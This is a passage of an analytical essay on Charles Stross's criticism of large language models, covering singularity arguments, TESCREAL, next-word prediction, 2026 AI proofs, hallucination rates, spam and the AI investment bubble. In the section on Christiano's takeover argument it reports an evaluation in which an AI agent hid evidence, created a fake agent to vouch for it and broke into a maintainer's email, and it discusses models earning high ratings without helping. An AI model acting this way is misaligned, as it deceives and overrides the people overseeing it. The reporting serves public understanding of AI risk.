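# Charles Stross's criticism of large language models and the generative AI boom

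## Who Stross is, and why a machine takeover is not his main worry

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh and a persistent critic of the current AI boom. Before he made a living from fiction, he worked as a technical writer, wrote for computer magazines and programmed for a startup during the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. His best-known book on machine intelligence is *Accelerando* (2005), a novel in nine linked stories that follows three generations of a family through the singularity, a supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can keep up with. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stross, Charles*, no earlier work in the genre had tried so fully to depict how such an event would affect human life.

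Stross publishes his opinions mostly on his blog, Charlie's Diary, and posts shorter, ruder ones on Mastodon and Bluesky. His profile, cstross, includes an instruction for chatbots to print a warning about the ethical use of AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of his criticism has concerned large language models (LLMs). Developers train these programs on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Generative AI is the wider category of systems that produce text, images, sound or code, rather than classify or measure things, as a spam filter does. Stross holds that LLMs are not intelligent, that investment in them is a bubble, and that the boom harms workers, writers and the public.

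Stross has written a singularity novel, but long before ChatGPT he rejected the view that machines will one day take over. His mind was largely made up on that question when he joined the argument about LLMs.

### A singularity novelist who does not believe in the singularity

By 2011, readers of *Accelerando* were writing to Stross on the assumption that he believed in all of it. He replied that year with a blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity*, and summed up his case by saying that Santa Claus doesn't exist.

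Stross's longer argument starts from the route to superintelligence that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge described in 1993, in which people first build a machine of roughly human intelligence. Stross thought this first step unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates to survive. People who pay for a machine want it to work and have no use for laziness, mood swings or motives of its own, so engineers will probably leave those traits out. A self-driving car, for example, would be less useful if it argued about the destination. Stross also saw a moral obstacle. If a program were conscious, switching it off might be murder, and societies might restrict such research as they restrict research on human embryos. He expected machines that sense and respond to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather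 than the commanding brain".

Stross could not rule out a machine that rapidly made itself godlike, but he judged it unlikely and thought it unwise to live as though it were coming in his lifetime. His argument was about what people would choose to build, and he assumed that the machines they built would turn out as they intended.

Eight years later, on 13 December 2019, Stross gave a talk called *Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?* at the University of Edinburgh's automation conference, *Automating our future*. He again dismissed the self-improving "brain-in-a-box". He argued that the danger is instead that people will keep building more complicated systems, which will be opaque and will "launder our unspoken prejudices" and build them into the social environment.

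An example from lending shows what "launder" means here. Suppose a bank trains a system on twenty years of its own lending decisions, and its loan officers spent those years turning down people from one side of town. The system will tend to turn them down too, but it will give the refusal as a score, so the applicant has no prejudiced officer to confront and no written rule to challenge. Stross said that as such systems grow more powerful, their decisions become harder to question or oppose. He called the threat "computer says no", with no right of appeal. The phrase is a British television catchphrase, spoken by a clerk who hides behind the screen.

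Both a crude scoring formula and a very capable model can do this damage, so progress in AI does not refute the worry. The worry is also compatible with the fear of a takeover, since a society could have both problems. In the Edinburgh talk, Stross gives good reasons to care about opaque systems now. In its key passage, he says he doesn't believe a takeover could happen, but his argument for that is in the 2011 post.

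By 2017, Stross was already more worried about another kind of artificial intelligence, the corporation. Boing Boing (2017) ran the abstract of a talk he gave that year under a headline describing limited companies as slow AIs. In the Edinburgh talk, he said that a corporation such as Boeing has no mind but works like a rules-based AI system, seeking revenue as an organism seeks food and treating people as replaceable cells.

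### The Torment Nexus talk

Stross gave his talk *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023) at a conference in Stuttgart that November. The title comes from a joke by the game designer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a tech company proudly announces that it has built one. Stross opened by apologizing, as a science fiction writer, for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs.

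His target was a cluster of beliefs with an ungainly name. TESCREAL is an acronym that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made for seven overlapping beliefs about the far future, which they say drive the race to build general AI. Stross made the same case for a wider public in an op-ed, Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction…* (2023). Between them, that op-ed and an essay hostile to the label, Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, gloss the seven roughly like this:

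- Transhumanism: people should use technology to think better and live longer.
- Extropianism: the same, plus settling space, AI and mind uploading (moving a human mind into a computer).
- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmism: close to extropianism, with the accent on humanity's future in the universe.
- Rationalism: here, a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason and decide.
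- Effective altruism: using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Stross defines the last item much more harshly. In the Stuttgart talk, he describes longtermists as people willing to disregard the suffering of "real existing human beings", for instance from climate change, if that brings the colonisation of the universe nearer. Many people could accept the milder definition but reject this one, and much of the talk's force depends on the harsher definition.

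He calls the bundle a secular religion because it gives humanity a destiny. People who doubt the plan then count as heretics rather than as people with a different estimate of the technology. He says the faith's ideas come from old science fiction. Hugo Gernsback, who launched the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, mixed capitalist success stories with frontier colonialism and a trust in technical fixes. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971, promoted Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov and was also, Stross writes, a racist. Stross traces the dreams of immortality and space colonies further back, to the Russian mystical philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov. He says later writers recycled this material to please an audience and never tested it against the world, and he compares the genre to an LLM trained on the output of earlier LLMs. A few of the teenagers who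 read these stories in the 1970s and 1980s became billionaires.

Stross is bothered by how tech billionaires spend their money. In the op-ed he puts the combined fortune of five of them at more than half a trillion dollars. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars, and Jeff Bezos prefers giant orbital habitats based on a 1970s plan. Peter Thiel funds AI, life extension and settlements at sea ("seasteading"). Mark Zuckerberg had by then spent $10 billion on a virtual world taken from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, and the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for unregulated technology. Stross told the Stuttgart audience that these men read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He also said the medical money they spend on their own immortality could have gone to a broad Covid vaccine.

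Shortly before the talk, the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, attended, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk on stage. The meeting produced a declaration calling for international cooperation on AI risks. In the talk, Stross described the summit as the place where AI marketing met the rationalists' obsession, with an agenda that came ultimately from stories by "popular entertainers like me". He thought it was bullshit. In his view, very rich people were using "shadow puppets" from half-remembered books to manipulate investment markets, and were steering public policy on privacy, face recognition and language models in the process.

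That passage makes two accusations that are in tension. A puppeteer knows that the puppet isn't real, but the men in the rest of the talk are believers who pay for longevity research because they don't want to die. Both descriptions may be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. The difference matters because talk of doom is no evidence about AI if it is a sales technique, but if the fear is sincere, someone should examine the reasons for it.

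Stross has continued to describe these beliefs as religious. In a 2025 interview with AFP, twenty years after *Accelerando*, he said TESCREAL is what you get when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion", combining ideas about technology the way earlier faiths combined ideas from many sources. In his September 2025 blog post *Interim update*, he wrote that frightened rich people are selling the public a number of things, including the notion that "true artificial intelligence is just around the corner".

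Stross has also used fiction to criticise ideas from his earlier work. His *August update* (August 2025) describes *Ghost Engine*, a space opera he began in 2015, as an attack on "the embryonic TESCREAL religion" and on the half-baked ideas about AI and uploading that he had explored in *Accelerando*. The book depicts an interstellar civilisation with no general AI and no singularity. He also told AFP about a story in which humanity's remote descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an uploaded heaven that nobody has built. "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" he asked. In January 2026 he was planning another rewrite of *Ghost Engine*, with publication no earlier than 2027.

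### Whether the history settles anything

Even if Stross is right about the belief's whole pedigree, from Fyodorov to Musk, that doesn't make the belief false. Moon rockets appeared in novels before anyone built one. The history is a reason to give less weight to the confidence of people who absorbed the idea at fourteen, but it leaves open how likely a takeover is. The ideas were also never purely fictional. The background reading that Stross set in 2011 consisted of an essay by Vinge, Hans Moravec's concept of uploading and Nick Bostrom's argument that we may live in a simulation, all offered as serious claims about the world.

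Many people who fear a takeover also make their case without appealing to destiny. In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, three evenings of talks in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems with goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

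In *Sock puppets*, Field (2026) begins the argument with how developers train models. At OpenAI, Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. A model can earn high ratings without actually helping anybody. Hinton's version of the argument was that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". Christiano's example came from an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Claude, Anthropic's model. An agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

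One evaluation falls far short of showing that humans will lose control of the planet, and the coin flip is Christiano's judgement, which neither report supports with a calculation. But the case does expose a weakness in Stross's 2011 argument. He reasoned that engineers would not give machines motives of their own because buyers have no use for them. Presumably no buyer asked for an agent that invents false witnesses. If training can produce behaviour that no customer wanted, demand alone does not determine what gets built, and engineers have to work to achieve the "serving hand". Stross does not address this argument in his blog posts from April 2025 to January 2026.

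The puppet theory fits Christiano poorly too. He is an insider who just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Wells reports that he hopes governments will sharply slow AI development, which someone acting for investors would be unlikely to request.

Both camps worry about losing human oversight, though their tone suggests a wider disagreement. Hinton asked how people can supervise a system far more intelligent than they are, and in 2019 Stross foresaw decisions that nobody could effectively question. But Stross attributes those decisions to an institution that uses a machine with no goals of its own to avoid blame, while Christiano thinks the machine itself may be pursuing a goal.

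Stross's separate claim that billionaires misread science fiction is better supported. In January 2026, according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), Musk told Pentagon leaders at a SpaceX site in Texas, "We want to make Star Trek real". That is direct evidence of influence, though *Star Trek* is hardly a dystopia. Noah Smith, in *In defense of science fiction*, accepts that readers sometimes mistake a warning for instructions. His example is *Liar's Poker*, which Michael Lewis wrote about the excesses of bond trading in the 1980s, and fans then asked him how to get into bond trading. Smith complains that Stross moves from this point to a different argument. The op-ed does argue both that billionaires misunderstood warnings and that Campbell's kind of fiction taught elitism and conquest, in which case they understood it correctly.

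Boucher and McAvan (2026), two literary scholars critical of the billionaires, rework Stross's claim in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. They quote his line about the road map, then look at what the executives say they read. Iain M. Banks, a socialist whose Culture novels imagine a society of plenty under the care of superintelligent machines, comes up repeatedly. Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg have all recommended or praised him, as have the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Boucher and McAvan agree that these readers miss Banks's irony, but they call the misreading "socially conditioned". They argue that an industry that expects to upend many people's work needs a picture of the future that makes the upheaval look worthwhile, and that Banks provides one. On this view, fiction supplies "ideological readymades" that executives use to explain or justify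 their plans, but its influence is not "strictly determinative".

That claim is weaker than Stross's, which is that the rich are trying to make their childhood reading come true. It is also easier to defend, and it fits the Texas speech, where *Star Trek* was part of a pitch to the Pentagon. Boucher and McAvan are at least as hostile to TESCREAL as Stross is, and they doubt that a machine would ever do more than simulate human reasoning. They still find it "highly credible" that extensions of current methods will produce a system between 2027 and 2032 that performs at postdoctoral level in every academic discipline.

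## What Stross says a language model does, and how the claim holds up

Stross dismissively calls an LLM "spicy autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. He probably didn't coin the name, since he uses it on Mastodon without explaining it, as if readers already knew it, but its origin is unclear. A similar phrase, "autocomplete on steroids", appears on his blog and in an essay by the economist Brad DeLong, which the reading list *August 2026 AI links* (2026) excerpts.

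The nickname combines several claims that need different evidence. Stross made one of them in *Barnum's Law of CEOs* (December 2025), a post about why executives are so impressed by LLMs. He wrote that a model does not answer a question but generates "something that closely resembles the semantic structure of an answer".

Stross described language models on 1 August 2026 in *On the non-use of AI in my writing process*, a post mainly about his own work. In the passage that *August 2026 AI links* quotes, he calls LLMs "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" and says they cannot connect the text they handle with anything in the world. He sees no reason to credit them with sentience. He thinks people do so anyway because they evolved to look for intentions behind events.

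Stross does not scorn all machine learning. On Mastodon he has granted that it has value in protein folding, drug design, physics and image recognition, and complained that LLMs get the headlines and the money. In *Interim update* he wrote that the work of AI data centres is "at best, deep learning", which means training neural networks with many layers. But the best-known protein-folding programs also use deep learning, so his objection to LLMs must be about what they do with language.

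### How next-word prediction works

Suppose a model receives the text "Charles Stross was born in". It calculates a probability for every word that could come next. The figures here are invented for illustration:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.46 |
| Edinburgh | 0.22 |
| London | 0.14 |
| 1964 | 0.11 |
| anything else | 0.07 |

The program picks a word, often by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and calculates a new table for the next word. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Stross was born in Leeds but lives in Edinburgh, so his name often appears near Edinburgh's in text. This model would give Edinburgh as his birthplace on roughly one draw in five. That would be a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, and the model would produce it by the same procedure as the right answer.

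In the first stage of training, developers run the program over real text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. The adjustments reduce a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. At 0.46 the penalty for "Leeds" is 0.78, and raising the probability to 0.60 lowers the penalty to 0.51. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

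Stross's description fits this stage fairly well, because the training favours likely text, and a common mistake can be likelier than the truth. But that doesn't mean the finished program only associates words. For example, the text "48,317 + 9,286 =" has one correct continuation, 57,603, and the training text may well not contain that sum. A model that reliably gives the right digits a high probability needs some procedure that works like addition. DeLong writes that LLMs "are not working a problem" and only estimate what people tend to say next. That describes the goal of the first stage of training, but it takes experiments to find out how a trained model meets that goal.

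Reinforcement learning then changes the goal of training. A developer might give the model a mathematics problem and have it write 100 attempts, of which 12 reach the right answer. Training makes the word sequences in those 12 attempts more likely and those in the other 88 less likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what has led to correct answers as well as what people have written. Producing one token at a time doesn't show how capable a model is, just as making one move at a time doesn't show how well a chess program plays.

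This method works best where a program can do the scoring. The AI writer Alberto Romero, in another essay excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*, points out that code either compiles or doesn't and a mathematical solution is either right or wrong, but there is no such clear signal that a sentence is good. Where people rate the answers instead, as in Christiano's work at OpenAI, an answer may only need to look good. So Stross's complaint about answer-shaped text should apply least to mathematics and code, and more to advice, history or a biography of Stross.

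### The 2026 proofs

Mathematics is a hard test for the claim that models only produce something like an answer, because a proof that only looks right is useless. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof, from about a century ago: a list of formal statements, A₁ to Aₙ, that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A computer can check every step of such a list, and fluent prose doesn't affect the result. Mathematicians use the language Lean to write proofs that can be checked this way.

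On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

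On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof is around 17 million lines of Lean long and also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, have verified it.

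No one had answered these questions before, so the models can't have copied the answers from their training text. Stross is wrong if he means that LLMs only imitate the form of an answer.

His defenders could reply that the models only supplied plausible guesses, and that checking them in Lean showed which were true. There is some truth in this, since such results can take much more than typing a question into a chat window. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, describes how OpenAI produced another famous result in September, on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Groups of agents tried different variants of the problem, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. The company fed an intermediate result back into the search, and its coding system, Codex, combined what the groups had learned. The agents reached a proposed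 solution after 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the Riemann proof also came largely from search. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by looking much further ahead than a person could. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, adds that the proof seems so far to have relied only on existing kinds of mathematics. That would have surprised Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao said on a podcast that the problem was still beyond AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

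But Lean can only check whether a step in a proof is valid, not whether it is useful. At any point there are endlessly many valid steps, and nearly all of them lead nowhere, so something has to propose steps worth trying. In the Navier–Stokes run, the model did this. Those proposals can still be called "plausible text" if the phrase includes text that takes a good deal of mathematical judgement to produce.

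In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), the mathematician Nestor Guillen gives more of the credit to people. Guillen argues that colleagues should greet a novel idea from an LLM as "a source of communal pride for mathematics", since the models draw on what mathematicians have built. Guillen points to a result on a related set of equations that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge announced the day before OpenAI announced its result. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen's point about credit is reasonable, but it doesn't help Stross much, because human mathematicians build on their predecessors too.

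None of this makes the models good at everything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He called the results "extraordinarily impressive" but said LLMs still didn't seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would have produced many more results. He expected this assessment to date quickly, and the Riemann proof arrived three months later.

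### What models do when they don't know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Stross's description holds up better for questions without such a test, which are most of the questions people ask chatbots.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index…* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1…* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

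Each rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the model with a 59% rate gives about 24 false answers and declines 16, while the model with a 4% rate gives one or two false answers and declines the rest. A user who can't check the facts would be much safer with the second model, though both give the same number of correct answers.

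So some leading models still often do what Stross describes, producing something that looks like an answer when they don't have one. But the gap between 4% and 59% also weakens his claim. All four models are LLMs, so this behavior can't simply follow from predicting text. It must depend a good deal on how developers train and set up the models.

Stross wrote his August post shortly before the run of famous proofs began. On 8 October, two days after OpenAI released the Unique Games proof, Stross (2026) posted a photo on Mastodon of a Microsoft slide advertising the most ports ever on a "Surace" laptop. He blamed AI for the missing letter and concluded that relying on it "*really does* rot the brain". He clearly still disliked the technology, but the joke is about people who use AI, and it doesn't show whether the new mathematics changed his view of what a model can do. The typo is also weak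 evidence that AI harms people's thinking, since presenters made spelling mistakes long before ChatGPT.

### Bodies, minds and lions

Stross's argument about embodiment starts from how an LLM stores language. The model converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training places the vector for "lion" near those for "gazelle" and "savannah" because the words appear in similar contexts. Stross concludes that the model, which has never seen or smelled a lion, has no way to connect the vector with the animal.

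The proofs do little to answer this worry, because mathematics is the subject where having a body matters least. Some people who build AI share part of the worry. Romero hypothesizes that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, doesn't believe language alone can lead to general AI and is betting instead on "world models", systems that can simulate the real world. On Romero's account, Hassabis still values LLMs but considers them incomplete.

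Stross's wording is too strong for current systems, though. Many models take in photographs as well as text. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets information about more than which words go together. These links to the world are more limited than a body's, and how much that matters probably depends on the task. Stross would need a further argument to show that a model without a body can't understand anything.

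Stross is more careful about sentience, the capacity to feel. He sees no reason to believe that language models have it, which is a weaker claim than saying they don't, and a sensible one on this evidence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows ability, but a machine could presumably have that ability without feeling anything. A high rate of bluffing doesn't show that a machine feels nothing, since people bluff too.

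Stross uses a story about lions to explain why people see a mind in the machine. If there is lion scat on the ground and the gazelles have stopped visiting the watering hole, it is wise to assume that lions are about. People carry this habit over to language and expect a mind behind any text. Joseph Weizenbaum observed this tendency at MIT in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that matched keywords and turned users' statements back into questions, and it is now called the ELIZA effect. *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compares it to the way people see faces in objects.

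The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot understands, but it doesn't show that the feeling is always wrong. In Stross's example there may well be a lion, and the habit of suspecting one survived because it was right often enough, or because a false alarm did so little harm. The best way to judge what a model can do is with tests that don't depend on anyone's impression of it. The Lean proofs are useful evidence because the ELIZA effect can't influence a proof checker.

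### Cheap text and spam

Stross also thinks LLM text is dangerous because it is plausible. In *LLMs are spam generators*, a Mastodon thread apparently from late 2025, he said as cstross that developers design LLMs to produce text human-like enough to pass a generic Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. "But really, all they are is spam generators," he wrote, and announced the arrival of the "spamularity". Another participant, talin, compared the effect to a zero-day exploit, an attack through a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Here the flaw is that people have learned to treat plausible writing as a sign that somebody took trouble over it.

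Stross told one participant, a developer called ViennaMike, "You're using code generators. Not the same thing, frankly". He said developers shouldn't generalise from their own experience to the public, who see only a "magic talking box". ViennaMike asked whether Stross was discounting the experience of developers who had found real value in LLMs, and added that the tools aren't great at writing but can help to organise and summarise material and do research.

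ViennaMike has the stronger argument. The leading code generators are LLMs, often the same models that hold conversations, so Stross saved his claim only by excluding the cases that contradict it. Those cases have since become stronger. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counts three major jumps in the ability of LLMs and coding agents in the year after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Still, the distinction Stross was trying to draw matters, because a programmer can run code to find out whether it works, while the recipient of a persuasive email often has no similar way to test it.

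His claim about spam is easier to defend if it concerns costs. In an early case from his own trade, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* reported a surge of machine-written stories in February 2023. That month 38% of its submissions were spam that led to bans, according to Willison in *A Concerning Trend*. *Clarkesworld* pays 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story would earn $600. If a machine can write one for ten cents, the spammer breaks even when one in 6,000 is accepted. A person who had to spend a week on each story wouldn't take those odds, but the editor still has to read the machine-written stories or filter them out.

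Later examples are sillier. In August 2025 the SF Encyclopedia (2025) complained of AI-generated sales pitches sent through its feedback form to authors with entries in the encyclopedia. One praised the cover of one of Guy N. Smith's least-known books, then tried to sell him promotional videos. Hellman (2026) reported on Mastodon that by November 2026 Project Gutenberg, the free online library, was getting LLM-written emails for authors who had been dead for over a hundred years.

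Better figures are available for music. The streaming service Deezer says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Typically, someone uploads a track and has bots play it to collect royalties. If 85% of the streams were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

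These numbers support Stross's claim about volume, and they suggest that much of this music exists to cheat a payment system. They also show that a large number of uploads needn't reach many people. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which must hold the listening figures down. An email inbox or a search engine may have weaker defences. False news does damage only when people believe it, and neither upload counts nor streams can measure belief. One person replying in Stross's thread suggested that people might become more critical after enough exposure, as already seemed to be happening with images and video.

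### Did ChatGPT write the tariffs?

Stross gave a much larger example of harm from plausible text in *Living in interesting times* (April 2025), where he wrote that the Trump administration had asked ChatGPT how to use tariffs to balance a trade deficit, accepted its incorrect answer and made it policy.

The Office of the US Trade Representative published the tariff formula in April 2025. It included several Greek letters, two of which had values that cancelled each other out, leaving the US goods deficit with a country divided by US goods imports from that country. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum tariff of 10%. For the European Union, a deficit of about $236 billion on imports of about $606 billion gives 39%, and so a tariff of 20%. Many economists thought this was a poor way to set tariffs, since a trade deficit doesn't measure another country's trade barriers.

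People soon found that ChatGPT and other chatbots would suggest much the same calculation when asked for an easy way to balance trade. That makes Stross's story a reasonable suspicion, but he presented it as fact, and the chatbots' answers don't show that any official asked one. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest formula for penalising deficits, so an official could have reached it without a chatbot.

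## The investment bubble: his reasoning and his forecasts

In *Living in interesting times*, the 7 April 2025 post in which he blamed ChatGPT for the tariffs, Stross also wrote that the collapse of the generative AI bubble "seems to be already happening". An investment bubble is a period in which asset prices and spending rise well beyond what later earnings can support. By April 2025, Stross had been calling the AI boom a bubble for about a year, and he had an explanation for why large, well-run companies kept paying for it.

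### Why the big companies keep spending

In a 2024 Mastodon thread, Stross drew part of his explanation from *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. ("CapEx" is capital expenditure, here mostly on data centres and their chips.) Cahn asks readers to imagine that they control the only AI company in the world and know for certain that AI will matter as much as the internet. He thinks they would wait for some revenue, see how the new cooling systems performed and build power plants in the right places. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't wait, because AI could either enlarge or destroy their cloud businesses, which rent out computing. Each also expects its rivals to buy up the available land, power and labour, so when one raises its spending, the others follow.

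Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said much the same in a remark that came up in Stross's thread, arguing that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Stross found the implications terrifying. "Our biggest corporations are locked in a prisoner's dilemma game," he wrote, and he expected about a trillion dollars to be lost when the bubble burst.

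Cahn doesn't use that term, and it fits only under certain conditions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Take two cloud companies, A and B, that will each earn $100 billion if neither builds AI data centres. Building costs $40 billion. A company that builds alone takes $60 billion of business from its rival, but if both build, neither takes anything. Suppose also that AI brings in no new money. The payoffs, which are purely illustrative, are in billions of dollars with A's first:

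| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 40, 120 |
| **A builds** | 120, 40 | 60, 60 |

If B holds back, A gets 120 by building and 100 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 60 by building and 40 by holding back. So A builds in either case. B reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 60, though each would have gotten 100 if both had held back.

Now suppose AI brings each builder $50 billion in new profit:

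| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 40, 170 |
| **A builds** | 170, 40 | 110, 110 |

Both companies still build, but now each is better off than if both had held back, so there is no dilemma. In general, let *C* be the cost of building, *G* the new profit from AI and *S* the business that a lone builder takes from its rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

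0 < *C* − *G* < *S*

The middle term is the net loss on building. If it is below zero, the spending pays for itself. If it is above *S*, each company would rather lose the customers than build, so neither builds.

Stross therefore has to assume that AI will earn less than it costs, which Cahn leaves open. Cahn writes that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational", and his subtitle separates the question "Will AI change the world" from whether spending is too high. High spending can't show whether AI will earn back its cost, because both companies build in both versions of the game. Their executives would also build without knowing which version they were in. Suppose AI has some chance of bringing each builder $100 billion and otherwise brings nothing. Building is the better choice however small that chance is, and once it exceeds 40%, both companies do better on average by building than if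 both had held back. High spending is therefore weak evidence that AI will pay off, and equally weak evidence that executives are acting irrationally.

The example also leaves out time. Real companies see each other's spending every quarter, so each could hold back for as long as its rivals did. But Cahn's point about scarce land and power suggests why this is hard: a company that waits a year may find the good sites gone.

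### A sector short of growth

Stross's *Interim update* (September 2025) and *The pivot* (October 2025) offer several reasons why investors were so keen to fund AI in the first place, which the game doesn't explain. The main one is the end of Moore's Law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stross says improvements in chips began to taper off after about 2002 and have now almost stopped. Tech companies can no longer sell a much better product each year, so they try to get more money from existing customers instead. Investors who grew used to easy returns will pay for anything that looks like growth.

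An interviewee in Salon (2026) gave two reasons why companies fear that their growth will stop. Executives who are paid in stock lose money when the share price drops. A growing company can also buy other companies with its own shares, which it creates "by typing zeros into a spreadsheet", while one that has stopped growing needs cash. This supports Stross's account of the companies' motive. But people desperate for growth may still find it, so the motive doesn't show that AI is a bad investment.

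Stross also says the boom keeps old fossil fuel plants burning and props up commercial property, because data centres can replace the demand for offices that Covid destroyed. The claim about power plants is plausible, since data centres use a great deal of electricity. The claim about property is doubtful, because companies usually build data centres on cheap land near a power line, which doesn't help the owner of an empty office tower. Stross doesn't show that anyone invests in AI for either purpose.

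His April 2024 post *The radiant future (of 1995)* added a political motive. Tomasz Rola, who recommended it on a mailing list for old-computer enthusiasts, said it explores the idea of the 1990s internet bubble delivering on its promises instead of fleecing investors. Another member stopped reading at a sentence, quoted in Rola's reply, where Stross says the current bubble is "pumped up by fascist-adjacent straight white males with an unadmitted political agenda". In Stross's account, that agenda was to protect their own wealth and privilege. He has also blamed the TESCREAL beliefs of rich investors and the appeal of chatbots to chief executives. Any of these could bring in money that a more cautious investor would withhold, but the return on that money depends on what customers spend.

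### Whether the companies can make money

In *Interim update*, Stross called AI "dot-com 3.0" and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had "a clear path to eventual profitability". That was a fair description in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public made it possible to check half of the claim. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the figures for the second and third quarters, and those for the first follow from the half-year totals:

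| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

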